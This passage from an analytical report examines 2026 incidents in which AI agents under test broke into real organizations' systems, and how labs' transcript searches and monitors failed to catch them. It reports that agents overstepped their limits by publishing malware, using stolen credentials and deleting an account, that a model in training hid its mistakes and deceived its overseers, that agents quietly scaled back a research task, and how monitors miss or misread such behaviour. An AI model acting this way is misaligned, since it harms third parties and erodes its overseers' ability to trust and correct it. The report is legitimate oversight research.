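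Legal exposure is a harder obstacle to remove. A company that tells another "our agents may have broken into your servers" gives it evidence for a lawsuit. OpenAI involved outside lawyers in its response, and they retained the security firm CrowdStrike. In the United States, this arrangement can help keep an investigation's findings out of court. But fear of liability doesn't seem to have caused the delay in July, since OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later.

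Liability could matter more for the data sites, where the attempts were small and the victims were unlikely to find out on their own. US law did not require OpenAI to disclose such incidents, although the European Union's AI Act might, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was developing a voluntary disclosure framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and called for broader laws covering every company. Lemieux and Abouzeid want details of individual incidents made public, along with a count of the cases that companies contained, because a record of failures alone can't show how often safeguards work. A disclosure law would help with incidents a company knows about and would rather not mention, but it would not have helped with the tokens in May unless it had also required OpenAI to look for them.

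## Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute: misconduct found by reading stored transcripts

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the stored transcripts of its hacking tests for agents that had reached the internet. It found three incidents the next day and a fourth in August. In each, Anthropic's model Claude had broken into real organizations' computers during a test that the company believed was offline, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed for weeks or months.

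### What was in the transcripts

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built the practice environments. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that everything was simulated and that Claude had no internet access. Claude did have access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. On September 9, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added the fourth incident.

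| Model | When it ran | What it did | When Anthropic found it | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's data | August | About seven months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Probably April | Took user data from a company and deleted an account | July 24 | About three months |
| Internal research model | June | Broke into one company's system | July 24 | Three to eight weeks |
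| Claude Mythos 5 | Between April and July 23 | Published malicious software, then used credentials leaked by a company that installed it | July 24 | Three months at most |

Anthropic has published few exact dates. Its July report places the earliest incidents in April. These were probably the Opus 4.7 runs, because Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models it named. The June date comes from a letter about the incidents that US congressman Casar wrote to Anthropic (Casar, 2026).

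The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the Mythos 5 transcript contains 1,881 actions. Some warning signs in the transcripts were in plain English. Before publishing its malicious package, Mythos 5 wrote that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." Opus 4.7 recognized that it was looking at real users' data. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and then tried to quit eight times, but the command for ending the task did not work. This transcript stayed unnoticed the longest, although a search for failed attempts to quit would probably have found it quickly.

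It is unclear who was responsible for reviewing the transcripts and network logs. Anthropic concedes that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Casar asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them", and complains that Anthropic's reply did not address the question. The misunderstanding about internet access fits Vaughan's account of divided labor fairly well, since one company wrote the instructions and another built the environment. There is less evidence about why the transcripts went unread. Each company may have relied on the other to check them, or nobody may have had the task, as with Knight Capital's emails.

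Anthropic ran AI monitors on some of its internal traffic. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a 186-page document, gives their coverage. One monitor read all of the model's reasoned output from certain common agent tools, but not the prompts. Another also read prompts, but covered only 0.2 percent of the kind of traffic in which, according to the blog, the hacking incidents occurred. Researchers reviewed about 50 runs a week by hand after software had filtered out false alarms.

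### How Anthropic searched, and what it missed

The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. At one minute per run, one person would have needed about 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work, so Anthropic used AI agents to search them. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day and had identified three incidents by the second.

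This speed is good evidence that machines can now review logs too long for people to read. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. A person reading transcripts at random would have had to read about 15,000 of them for an even chance of finding one of the six. But the same search had been possible for months, and Anthropic began it only after another company's accident prompted it. None of the three victim organizations had given Anthropic a reason to search, and the two that replied when Anthropic contacted them had not noticed the intrusion.

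The July search missed the January incident because the AI agents failed to find one set of transcripts from tests with internet access, so the January transcript was not read. Anthropic says it relied on this kind of search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, staff found and scanned the missing set while assembling material for METR's independent investigation. On September 2, Casar asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic could not truthfully have confirmed this, because the January incident was not among the three.

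Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began its scan, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the scan as the way it found them. The scan is better understood as a check for other incidents. It is reassuring that the scan found the known cases again, but four cases are too few to estimate how many unknown ones it would miss. The article makes a stronger point when it says that disclosure laws cover only the incidents a company knows about, and that finding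 out is expensive.

### Two readings of the same events

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) On this reading, Claude attacked real systems because it had been misinformed, and its belief that they were simulated was arguably reasonable. Six weeks later, Anthropic concluded that Claude's behavior was misaligned in two ways. Its reasoning was biased, in that it interpreted evidence to justify continuing, and it was reckless, in that it kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

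Anthropic had already read the important passages in July. Its first report quotes Mythos 5's remark about a real-world attack and describes how the model then rejected the idea, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It also notes that Mythos 5 went to such lengths to publish the package that a human participant would probably have realized the internet was real. The investigators still treated the model's stated belief as its actual belief. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

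The company changed its mind mostly because of a set of experiments. In one, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the evidence to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such evidence as real only three times, or about 1 percent of the time. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but it rarely did so during the task.

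Researchers also replayed the run from the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But it acted outside the test in about 45 percent of replays with or without the added signs. It stopped doing so only when the computer's output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed the internet wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made an attack less likely.

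The experiments also weakened July's most hopeful finding. The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognizing a real company, and Anthropic had cited this as grounds for "cautious optimism". When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the original stop may have been luck. A single transcript can't show how likely the model was to stop, because it records only one run.

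Someone who has only the log may therefore be unable to determine what it means, even after reading every line. Anthropic could run the same models again with altered evidence. Irregular or a regulator would need access to the models to do the same, and one of them was a model Anthropic had never planned to release.

The September reading is not certain either. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, and its attempts to examine the model's internal state were inconclusive. It relied heavily on AI models to classify the results, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The day after publication, Anthropic also corrected the number of systems the internal model had entered from several to one.

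Still, the second reading is more credible. It rests on more evidence and is less convenient for Anthropic, whose July report had listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic judged its own models in both reports. It has agreed to give METR access to its transcripts and to let employees share confidential information.

One of Anthropic's monitors made much the same mistake as the July investigators. When Anthropic tested it on the incidents, it flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's chain of thought led it to treat everything as unreal. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about half. If the monitor sampled actions one by one at the 0.2 percent rate, it would have read about four of the 1,881 actions and, with the chain of thought included, had roughly a 4 percent chance of flagging at least one.

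Hiding the reasoning from monitors would not work in every case. In the internal model's run, the monitor probably detected the harm only because the model described it in its chain of thought. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning might have caught both cases, but would probably also have raised more false alarms.

Anthropic could revise its judgment only because it had kept the transcripts. In another case, described by rud.is, an agent deleted many jobs on a sensitive group of computers, and the company found out from the damage. Logging did not cover the employee who had started the agent. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

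### The Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behavior much sooner. It ran seven models on two practice networks, 122 times in total, and deliberately gave the agents internet access with the developers' safeguards against hacking turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between July 25 and 28, 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

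AISI discovered this through its general security monitoring, not by reading transcripts. On the morning of July 28, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team responsible for the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI had stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, at most three days after the first unsanctioned action. Over the following hours and days, it used automated scanning and expert readers to review the full set of runs.

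The small number of runs made this review much easier, but one agent's traffic triggered the alert and could have done so among thousands of runs. The share of affected runs matters more than the total when someone reads only a sample. A random sample of 20 of AISI's runs would have had about an 85 percent chance of including at least one of the ten, compared with less than one chance in a thousand for a sample of 20 from Anthropic's 141,006.

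Anthropic should have been able to catch the problem from its network traffic more easily than AISI. Its tests were meant to be offline, so any connection to an outside address was a sign that something was wrong. AISI had allowed such connections, so it needed a tool that could recognize suspicious ones. A basic network alert could have exposed the January run on the day it happened, however many other tests Anthropic was running.

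AISI was also somewhat lucky. The only alert AISI mentions was about the anonymity network, which the agent used to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosts the software project. AISI concedes that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It is auditing its past tests for similar behavior it may have missed, so its quick response in July doesn't show that it caught every earlier case.

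Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on July 23, and by July 24 it knew that Mythos 5 had published malicious software during a test. AISI was running the same model with open internet access from July 25. Neither Anthropic's July report nor AISI's post mentions a warning from one to the other. Anthropic had little time, and did not notify Irregular and the affected organizations until July 27. But as at NASA, whom people told could also have depended on what they thought a warning sign meant. If Anthropic thought the problem was a wrongly configured test environment, it had no obvious reason to warn a tester that had opened the internet on purpose, whereas recklessness in the model was something everyone testing Mythos 5 needed to know about.

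AISI was more careful than Anthropic had been about what the agents believed. In its technical report, which Willison quotes, AISI left open how far the model had understood that its targets were real people.

In many of the troubled runs, the agent's task had become impossible or looked impossible, which could help reviewers decide which transcripts to read first. The early Opus 4.6 had broken the connection to its target, and the internal research model's target shut down automatically partway through the run. AISI had sometimes misconfigured its instructions so that the agent believed the challenge had no permitted solution. ExploitGym's unsolved tasks had a similar role at OpenAI. Looking for impossible tasks would not find every case, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. But when Anthropic replayed the internal model's run and offered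 it an approved way to quit, the model took it every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

### A notebook that nobody opened for three days

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also describes a case in which researchers followed an experiment's results but not the text behind them. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the website yage.ai, gives a detailed account. Anthropic had asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automatic scorer. The researchers mostly followed the scores, datasets and summaries.

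One agent became uneasy about the task. It recognized that the work was legitimate safety research, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and other agents read the entry and did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that several agents had stopped looking for new techniques.

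The scores accurately measured the quality of the datasets, but not whether the agents were still trying to invent anything. Refinements of old techniques evidently scored well enough. NASA's top-level reviewers had a similar problem with their single page about the O-rings, but the researchers could have opened the notebook at any time and understood it in a few minutes.

The commentary describes the agents' behavior as passive resistance that went unnoticed. This fairly describes the effect, but the agents did not hide their behavior from anyone who looked. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz sees it as a failure of process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust, and doubts that it was a failure of alignment. He argues that a model that is going to refuse should be free to do so openly. If an agent could send its refusal directly to a researcher, no one would have to open a notebook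 to find it.

The researchers noticed within days because they had an idea of how fast the work should go. People who check only whether the model found the flag in a capture-the-flag test have no such comparison. A run in which Claude attacks a stranger's server and still fails looks the same to them as any other failure. According to the commentary, Anthropic's larger worry about the notebook case is that future agents may not write down their reasons. Researchers who opened the notebook would then find nothing unusual and would have only the slow progress as evidence.

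## METR and Redwood: what it took to read 1,300 transcripts

Anthropic and AISI searched the records of their own tests. METR and Redwood Research's outside investigation of the OpenAI incident is more useful for judging whether anyone can read records on this scale. Wijk and colleagues described their method in detail, including how much of the record they had, what the reading cost and where their AI assistants went wrong. OpenAI did not pay them, but it let them use its models for free, and they estimate they used about $400,000 of computing credit.

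### Three visits

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had originally planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, largely because of doubts about the data.

METR and Redwood began with about 80 transcripts. During the first visit OpenAI added about 200 more, and late on the last day it provided a full copy of the agents' message board. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address.

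The investigators then tested how complete this set was. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and had an AI agent look for the transcripts in which other agents had written them. It found the transcripts for only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. After four days on site and two drafts, the investigators still had not received transcripts of most of that activity.

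For the third visit OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, using a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board. Some duplicated earlier transcripts, and the combined set came to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated the 100-message test, the AI agent found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. The investigators estimate that the final set contains slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board in the week they studied.

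The investigators' understanding changed once they had fuller data. One of them wrote that it had "shifted greatly" on the last visit, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). For example, they had taken the word PHASEONE for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned on the third visit that it was the name of one of the board's main organizers.

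Jackson and Ford object that the company that built the agents chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The history of the visits supports their objection, because a report based on OpenAI's first selection would have been thinner and partly mistaken. After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because collecting more would take a long time, but later collected it anyway, so this history doesn't suggest that it was hiding the rest. The investigators also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from letting outsiders in and that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting, although they stand by their conclusions.

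About 95 percent of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had deactivated and said was closed even to its own researchers. The investigators therefore could not test what the agents had believed by replaying runs with altered evidence, as Anthropic later did with Mythos 5, and had to rely on what the agents wrote.

### Sixty-five years of reading

OpenAI withheld some of the exact figures, but most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. A token, the unit of text a language model processes, averages about three quarters of an English word. If the average transcript had 2 million tokens, which may be too low, the 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.95 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 100 hours to read an average transcript and 130,000 hours to read them all.

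OpenAI limited how much text the investigators could send to its models each minute, and raised the limit on the second and third visits.

| Reader | Speed | Time to go through 2.6 billion tokens once |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 250 words a minute | 65 years of 2,000 working hours |
| AI, first visit | 40 million tokens a minute | 65 minutes |
| AI, second visit | 180 million tokens a minute | About 14 minutes |
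| AI, third visit | 400 million tokens a minute | Six and a half minutes |

If the three investigators had each read for ten hours a day for all six days, together they would have finished one transcript and most of a second. Hiring more people would hardly have helped. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, paying people to read the whole set once would cost $6.5 million, about 16 times what the investigators spent on AI, and their AI models went through the set many times.

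The machine times are lower limits because they cover only reading the text. A model also has to write down what it found, and someone has to decide what it should look for. The investigators ran twelve full searches of the transcripts, each for a different type of behavior, such as deceiving people or helping other agents for no clear benefit. Reading the transcripts twelve times at the highest rate would still take less than an hour and a half.

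The message board was much smaller than the transcripts, but harder to make sense of. The part of OpenAI's software store that held it contained about 20 million entries, of which roughly 1.2 million belonged to the board. Most of those were pieces of files that agents had split up to get them through. Once the investigators had reassembled the files, they had about 6,000 of them, along with about 63,000 ordinary messages.

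At ten seconds each, those messages would take 175 hours to read, so three people working ten-hour days could just about have read them all in time. They would have understood little, because the investigators found the agents' shorthand hard to interpret without knowing which agent had written each message and what that agent was doing. The investigators needed the transcripts for that information, and at 2.6 billion tokens these were too long for people to read in the same period.

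The transcripts also gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for the actions in between, so the investigators could not put events in order across agents. They estimated the missing times from clues, such as moments when an agent had checked the date. When they tested this method on actions whose time they knew, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and also concluded that a detailed log does not necessarily contain sufficient evidence.

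### What the AI readers got wrong

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's public model, did most of the reading for the investigators and often managed agents of their own. The investigators call these readers "often unreliable" and give examples.

Some of the mistakes were ordinary errors of fact. While preparing a figure for an early draft, one AI reader missed a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third was told to look for anything interesting, and many of its claims proved unfounded when the investigators checked them, although it found some useful cases of conflict between agents. An early search for deception missed small falsified entries that agents had put into some transcripts.

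More worryingly, the AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had described the change as harmless. The AI reader that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to look again, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from the board, meaning the other agents.

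This fault matters more than the missed data because it always biases readings in the same direction. A second reading will catch many mistakes if they are unrelated, but if the readers all sympathize with the agents, it will tend to confirm the first, as it did here. Anthropic's monitor showed a similar weakness when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing around it was real.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice for reading the transcripts because about 5 percent of the agents in the incident had been running on it. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. On X, Greenblatt added that the AI readers were about as capable as the agents they were reviewing. A reader that capable may be able to follow what an agent did, but it has little advantage over an agent trying to mislead it.

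A model from another company would have been more independent, but the investigators were working with OpenAI's confidential data on its premises, and another company's model might have refused the work. Even with GPT-5.6 Sol, safeguards against hacking interfered with the work until OpenAI gave the investigators a version without them.

### A thousand pages about the log

The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to understand, and they often failed to highlight the most important findings. At 500 words a page, one person could read a thousand pages in about 33 hours, far less than 65 years. But the investigators also had to interview OpenAI's staff, work out what data was missing, check the AI readers' claims and write their own report. They did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches.

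Those three searches covered large joint projects, how agents organized themselves into teams, and attempts to evade security checks. All three topics were important in an incident where hundreds of agents had cooperated to break into a company. The investigators left part of the reporting on the logs unread, and for the last topic they fell back on examples from their second visit, when they had less than a quarter of the transcripts.

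At NASA, summaries of the O-ring damage shrank until only a single page reached the top review. The investigators' summaries, by contrast, were still too long. Unlike NASA's senior officials, the investigators could open the original record whenever they doubted a summary. They did this as often as they could, but a short passage made little sense without much of the surrounding transcript. They write that in practice they had to defer to the AI readers "to a substantial extent".

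Their findings therefore deserve different amounts of trust. The number of agents on the board matches the result of a plain text search, so it hardly depends on the AI readers' judgment. The number that joined the attack comes from a model's classification of the transcripts. The account of the agents' motives depends most on the AI readers, because these readers chose most of the passages the investigators read themselves. The investigators suspect that this selection made the agents look better intentioned, or more impressive and better coordinated, than they were.

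Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", after the slang word for low-quality AI output. More seriously, he concluded that there are no good methods yet for understanding what a large group of agents is doing and why. But the investigators write that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. Both judgments seem right, but on the assumptions above "enough time" means decades, so the realistic alternative to a flawed AI reading was for people to read a few excerpts.

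### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows how much the AI readers missed in the OpenAI transcripts, because there is no complete list of what was there to find. Other researchers have measured how much AI readers miss by using records where people had already established what was there.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) has the longest record among these studies, covering 21,730 test runs and about 2.5 billion tokens. The token count is close to the estimate for the OpenAI transcripts, but each run was far shorter, averaging about 115,000 tokens. The researchers had AI models search 1,634 of the transcripts and found agents that had looked up the answers online or written made-up results into their code to pass a test. They had finished running one agent before a similar search revealed that its built-in examples included real questions from the test, which made its scores worthless.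 They also checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, which can show how many flags were wrong but not how many problems the models missed.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had human annotators mark the first mistake in each of a set of agents' runs, then tested whether six leading models could find the same step. The best results were finding it in 26.8 percent of the software engineering runs and 32.3 percent of the runs in which agents operated a computer, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer. The runs averaged about 30 steps and none had more than 200, so they were far shorter than Anthropic's Mythos 5 transcript.

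The same models did better when they only had to judge whether a run had failed, rather than find the exact step where it went wrong, although each of them either marked too many good runs as failures or passed too many bad ones. Several of their makers have since released newer models, which may do better. Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model on the annotators' labels, and it found the first mistake more often than any of the six much larger models. It also worked on scientific tasks that it had not seen in training. The large models' weakness may come mostly from a lack of training in this kind of reading.

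Human readers also disagree about long records. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 graduate students to work through failed runs and mark the step that introduced the fatal error. The runs averaged 156 steps. When two students marked the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and 38.1 percent of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements and removed the cases that stayed unclear.

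A model that received the whole log at once found the step named in that answer key in 7.6 percent of runs. The best method raised this to 24.1 percent by having the model summarize the log in sections, pick out suspicious steps and reread the original text of each. Both figures come from a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so they are better evidence about the methods than about what AI can do in general. The students' disagreement suggests that no reader could get close to 100 percent without the experts' help.

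Long records can also cause false alarms. In *Paranoid Monitors*, a study of AI models that supervise agents, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher average suspicion scores than malicious ones once the text exceeded 30,000 tokens. The result comes from one bank-transfer task whose records the researchers lengthened artificially, so it may not hold for real transcripts. But the OpenAI transcripts were often more than a hundred times that 30,000-token length.

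### A test modeled on the investigation

The test most similar to the METR and Redwood investigation is *How good are slop-vestigators?*, published in September 2026 and named after Greenblatt's joke. It uses the logs of the German wiki where OpenAI's agents had traded answers. The researchers took 38 findings from the human report on that incident and asked AI models to work out from the logs what had happened and report it in at most 3,000 words. Another model scored the reports, mainly on how many of the 38 findings they contained.

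The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, averaged 51.5 percent, although it often handed over to an older model partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol came second, scoring 29 percent with ten minutes, 38.8 percent with thirty minutes and 48.6 percent with two hours. More time might have helped the AI readers at OpenAI too, but some models did worse with two hours than with thirty minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request to investigate, so an outside model may refuse to read a company's logs.

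OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4 percent, partly because it ranked its findings badly. When the researchers let it write 5,000 words, its coverage of the findings improved more than that of any other model they tested this way. It had found facts that it left out of the shorter report. Wijk and colleagues had the same complaint about their thousand pages, which suggests that choosing what to tell people is a separate skill from finding it, and that a more capable model won't necessarily choose better.

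OpenAI's models were also less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. They were similarly unlikely to suggest it when the researchers changed the names in the logs so that the agents appeared to be Anthropic's. The researchers found no statistically significant sign that models protected their own maker.

The scores measure agreement with a human report, so a model would get no credit for finding something that people had missed. A reader of the study also pointed out in a comment that the models received a fixed set of data and never had to notice that some of it was missing. At OpenAI, the 100-message test revealed the missing data, and that discovery improved the report more than any faster reading could have. The 100-message test also suited AI readers, because searching 1,300 transcripts for the author of one message would take a person far too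 long. An AI reader that finds the author can point to the action that created the message, and a person can check that without trusting the AI's judgment of what the agent meant.

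## OpenAI's automated monitors: can machines read everything?

Much of what went wrong at NASA began with a shortage of readers, so staff cut thick packages of charts to a page or two as they passed them up the hierarchy. A company that runs AI agents can instead assign monitors to read every original transcript rather than a summary.

A monitor can also read doubts that an agent tells nobody, because the agent often still writes them in its chain of thought. Nobody at NASA had such a record on the night before the Challenger launch, when listeners in Alabama and Florida took the silence in Utah for agreement. Some monitors can also act on what they read. OpenAI describes one that follows an agent's entire run and "can pause the session and alert the user". Such a monitor could act on a recorded warning without depending on who reports to whom.

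If this is right, structural secrecy came from human limits that no longer apply, and the comparison to Challenger fails. OpenAI's monitoring program is a good test of the claim because the company published figures on it months before the July break-in and described its gaps afterward.

### The March figures

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9 percent of the traffic from coding agents used inside the company. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from custom or local setups. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It read everything an agent saw and did, including the chain of thought, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

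The monitor had been running for five months and had read tens of millions of runs, according to IT Brief UK. No real conversation had triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserved for behavior such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals. About 1,000 conversations had triggered moderate alerts, which a safety oversight team and a security incident team reviewed. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI staff testing the system.

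That is about seven moderate alerts a day. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, one run in 20,000 produced a moderate alert. Target's security staff received a few hundred events a day, so OpenAI's reviewers had a much lighter load, even though their monitor read far more than any person could. This is good evidence that a company can use a machine to read nearly all of one kind of record without overwhelming its staff.

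OpenAI's evidence that the monitor found the real problems is weaker. The relevant measure is recall, the share of real problems that a monitor flags. OpenAI's main evidence on recall was that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. If employees had reported 30 cases, and these were a random sample of all the real ones, flagging all 30 would imply with 95 percent confidence that recall was at least 90 percent. But employees report what they happen to notice, and those cases are probably also the easiest for a monitor to find. The comparison can't reveal problems that both the employees and the monitor missed.

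The monitor also checked agents' actions after they happened. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a shorter delay would make the monitor more useful for security and might eventually let it check actions before agents take them.

METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reported in its June 26 review of GPT-5.6 Sol that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehavior. It nevertheless called the detection of this behavior "a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment". METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring had caught these tendencies, it would probably catch worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

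OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to its software store on the same day, June 26, when their message board there was already six weeks old. This doesn't refute METR's point, because METR was discussing models in everyday use inside the company, and those agents were taking a test. But METR relied partly on incidents that OpenAI had chosen to share, an example of what Vaughan calls information dependence. The incidents a monitor caught also can't show how many it missed.

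### Which records got a reader

The 99.9 percent figure applied to only one kind of work. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that its monitoring had historically concentrated on coding agents "rather than research workloads". No monitor read the ExploitGym evaluations in July. Someone who heard only the percentage could easily have assumed that OpenAI was reading almost everything its agents did.

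By August, OpenAI was using a much weaker phrase, "a significant majority", to describe its earlier coverage of internal coding agents. It did not explain the change. Staff may have started using agents in places the monitor did not reach, or OpenAI may have counted differently or worded the later statement more cautiously.

Leaving even 0.1 percent of runs unmonitored can matter. If the share in March was also 0.1 percent, 20,000 of every 20 million runs went unmonitored. Those runs came from unusual setups, where an agent may also have unusual access, so they were not a random sample. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts had a similar flaw. It missed only one set of transcripts, and that set contained an incident.

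This is the main weakness in the argument against the Challenger parallel. A company can have a monitor read every transcript, but people decide which transcripts it covers, and they tend to decide for one kind of work at a time. OpenAI had a monitor on its coding agents but not on its hacking tests. The division of labor no longer determined who had time to read a record, but it seems to have influenced which records were monitored.

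OpenAI's monitoring gap is much easier to fix than NASA's problem. Once OpenAI recognized the gap, it could extend an existing program to the evaluations, while NASA could not have hired enough engineers to read every page. But someone had to recognize the gap first, and it remained open even after the two employees warned executives about weak monitoring before the break-in.

### Six weeks at 20 percent

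OpenAI also had a monitor that read only part of a record. On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which introduced six reports of unexpected or worrying behavior from the previous six months. Lemieux and Abouzeid summarize an OpenAI report on the training of GPT-5.6 Sol.

When a long task produces more text than a model can work with at once, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. During training, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol put instructions in these summaries to conceal their mistakes. One proposed inventing historical data and being "transparent only if asked". The model often followed the instructions. OpenAI suspects that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. A monitor that covered 20 percent of the training samples caught the behavior six weeks later.

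The 80 percent of samples that the monitor did not read may not fully explain the delay. If the monitor recognizes every bad sample it reads, and each bad sample has an independent 20 percent chance of being read, then the chance of missing all *n* bad samples is 0.8 to the power *n*, which falls as *n* grows.

| Bad samples so far | Chance that the monitor has caught none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
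| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 50 | About 1 in 70,000 |

On average, such a monitor's first catch would be the fifth bad sample. Sampling could therefore explain a six-week delay only if the behavior was very rare. With one bad sample a week, the monitor would have a 26 percent chance of missing all of them for six weeks. With one a day, the chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. Lemieux and Abouzeid do not say how many cases there were, but if the model "often" followed these instructions, there were probably more than a handful.

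Low recall is a more likely cause. A reminder to keep quiet about a mistake is one line in a long record and may look like an ordinary note unless the reader already knows about the mistake. If the monitor recognized only one in ten of the bad samples it read, it would have a 2 percent chance of catching each reminder and an 82 percent chance of missing all of the first ten.

The bad samples may also have all come from one type of task, and OpenAI may have monitored a fifth of the task types instead of a random fifth of the samples from each. In that case, the chance of missing the concealment would have stayed at 80 percent no matter how many bad samples there were.

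The monitor may also have worked well while the people reviewing its alerts were slow. It could have flagged samples in the first week that nobody opened until the sixth, or that reviewers closed one at a time without seeing a pattern. OpenAI might also have run the monitor long after the agents had finished, or started it late. "Caught" could refer to the monitor's first alert or to the day someone understood it.

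These causes need different remedies. Reading every sample would take about five times as much computing and would solve the problem only if sampling or clustering had caused it. With a recall of one in ten, it would raise the chance of catching each bad sample from 2 percent to only 10 percent. If people weren't reading the alerts, producing more of them would make things worse. The delay would clearly resemble structural secrecy only in that last case, and the available facts don't show that alerts went unread.

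Delayed review does more damage during training than it does with finished work. If OpenAI is right that deception earned higher rewards, each week of delay further trained the model to deceive.

### What false alarms cost

A monitor that reads every run creates work for the people who check its alerts. The amount of work depends mostly on the false alarm rate, the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags by mistake.

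Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs a month, and 100 of them contain a real problem. A monitor with 90 percent recall flags 90 of those and misses 10. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it also flags about 10,000 of the nearly 10 million harmless runs.

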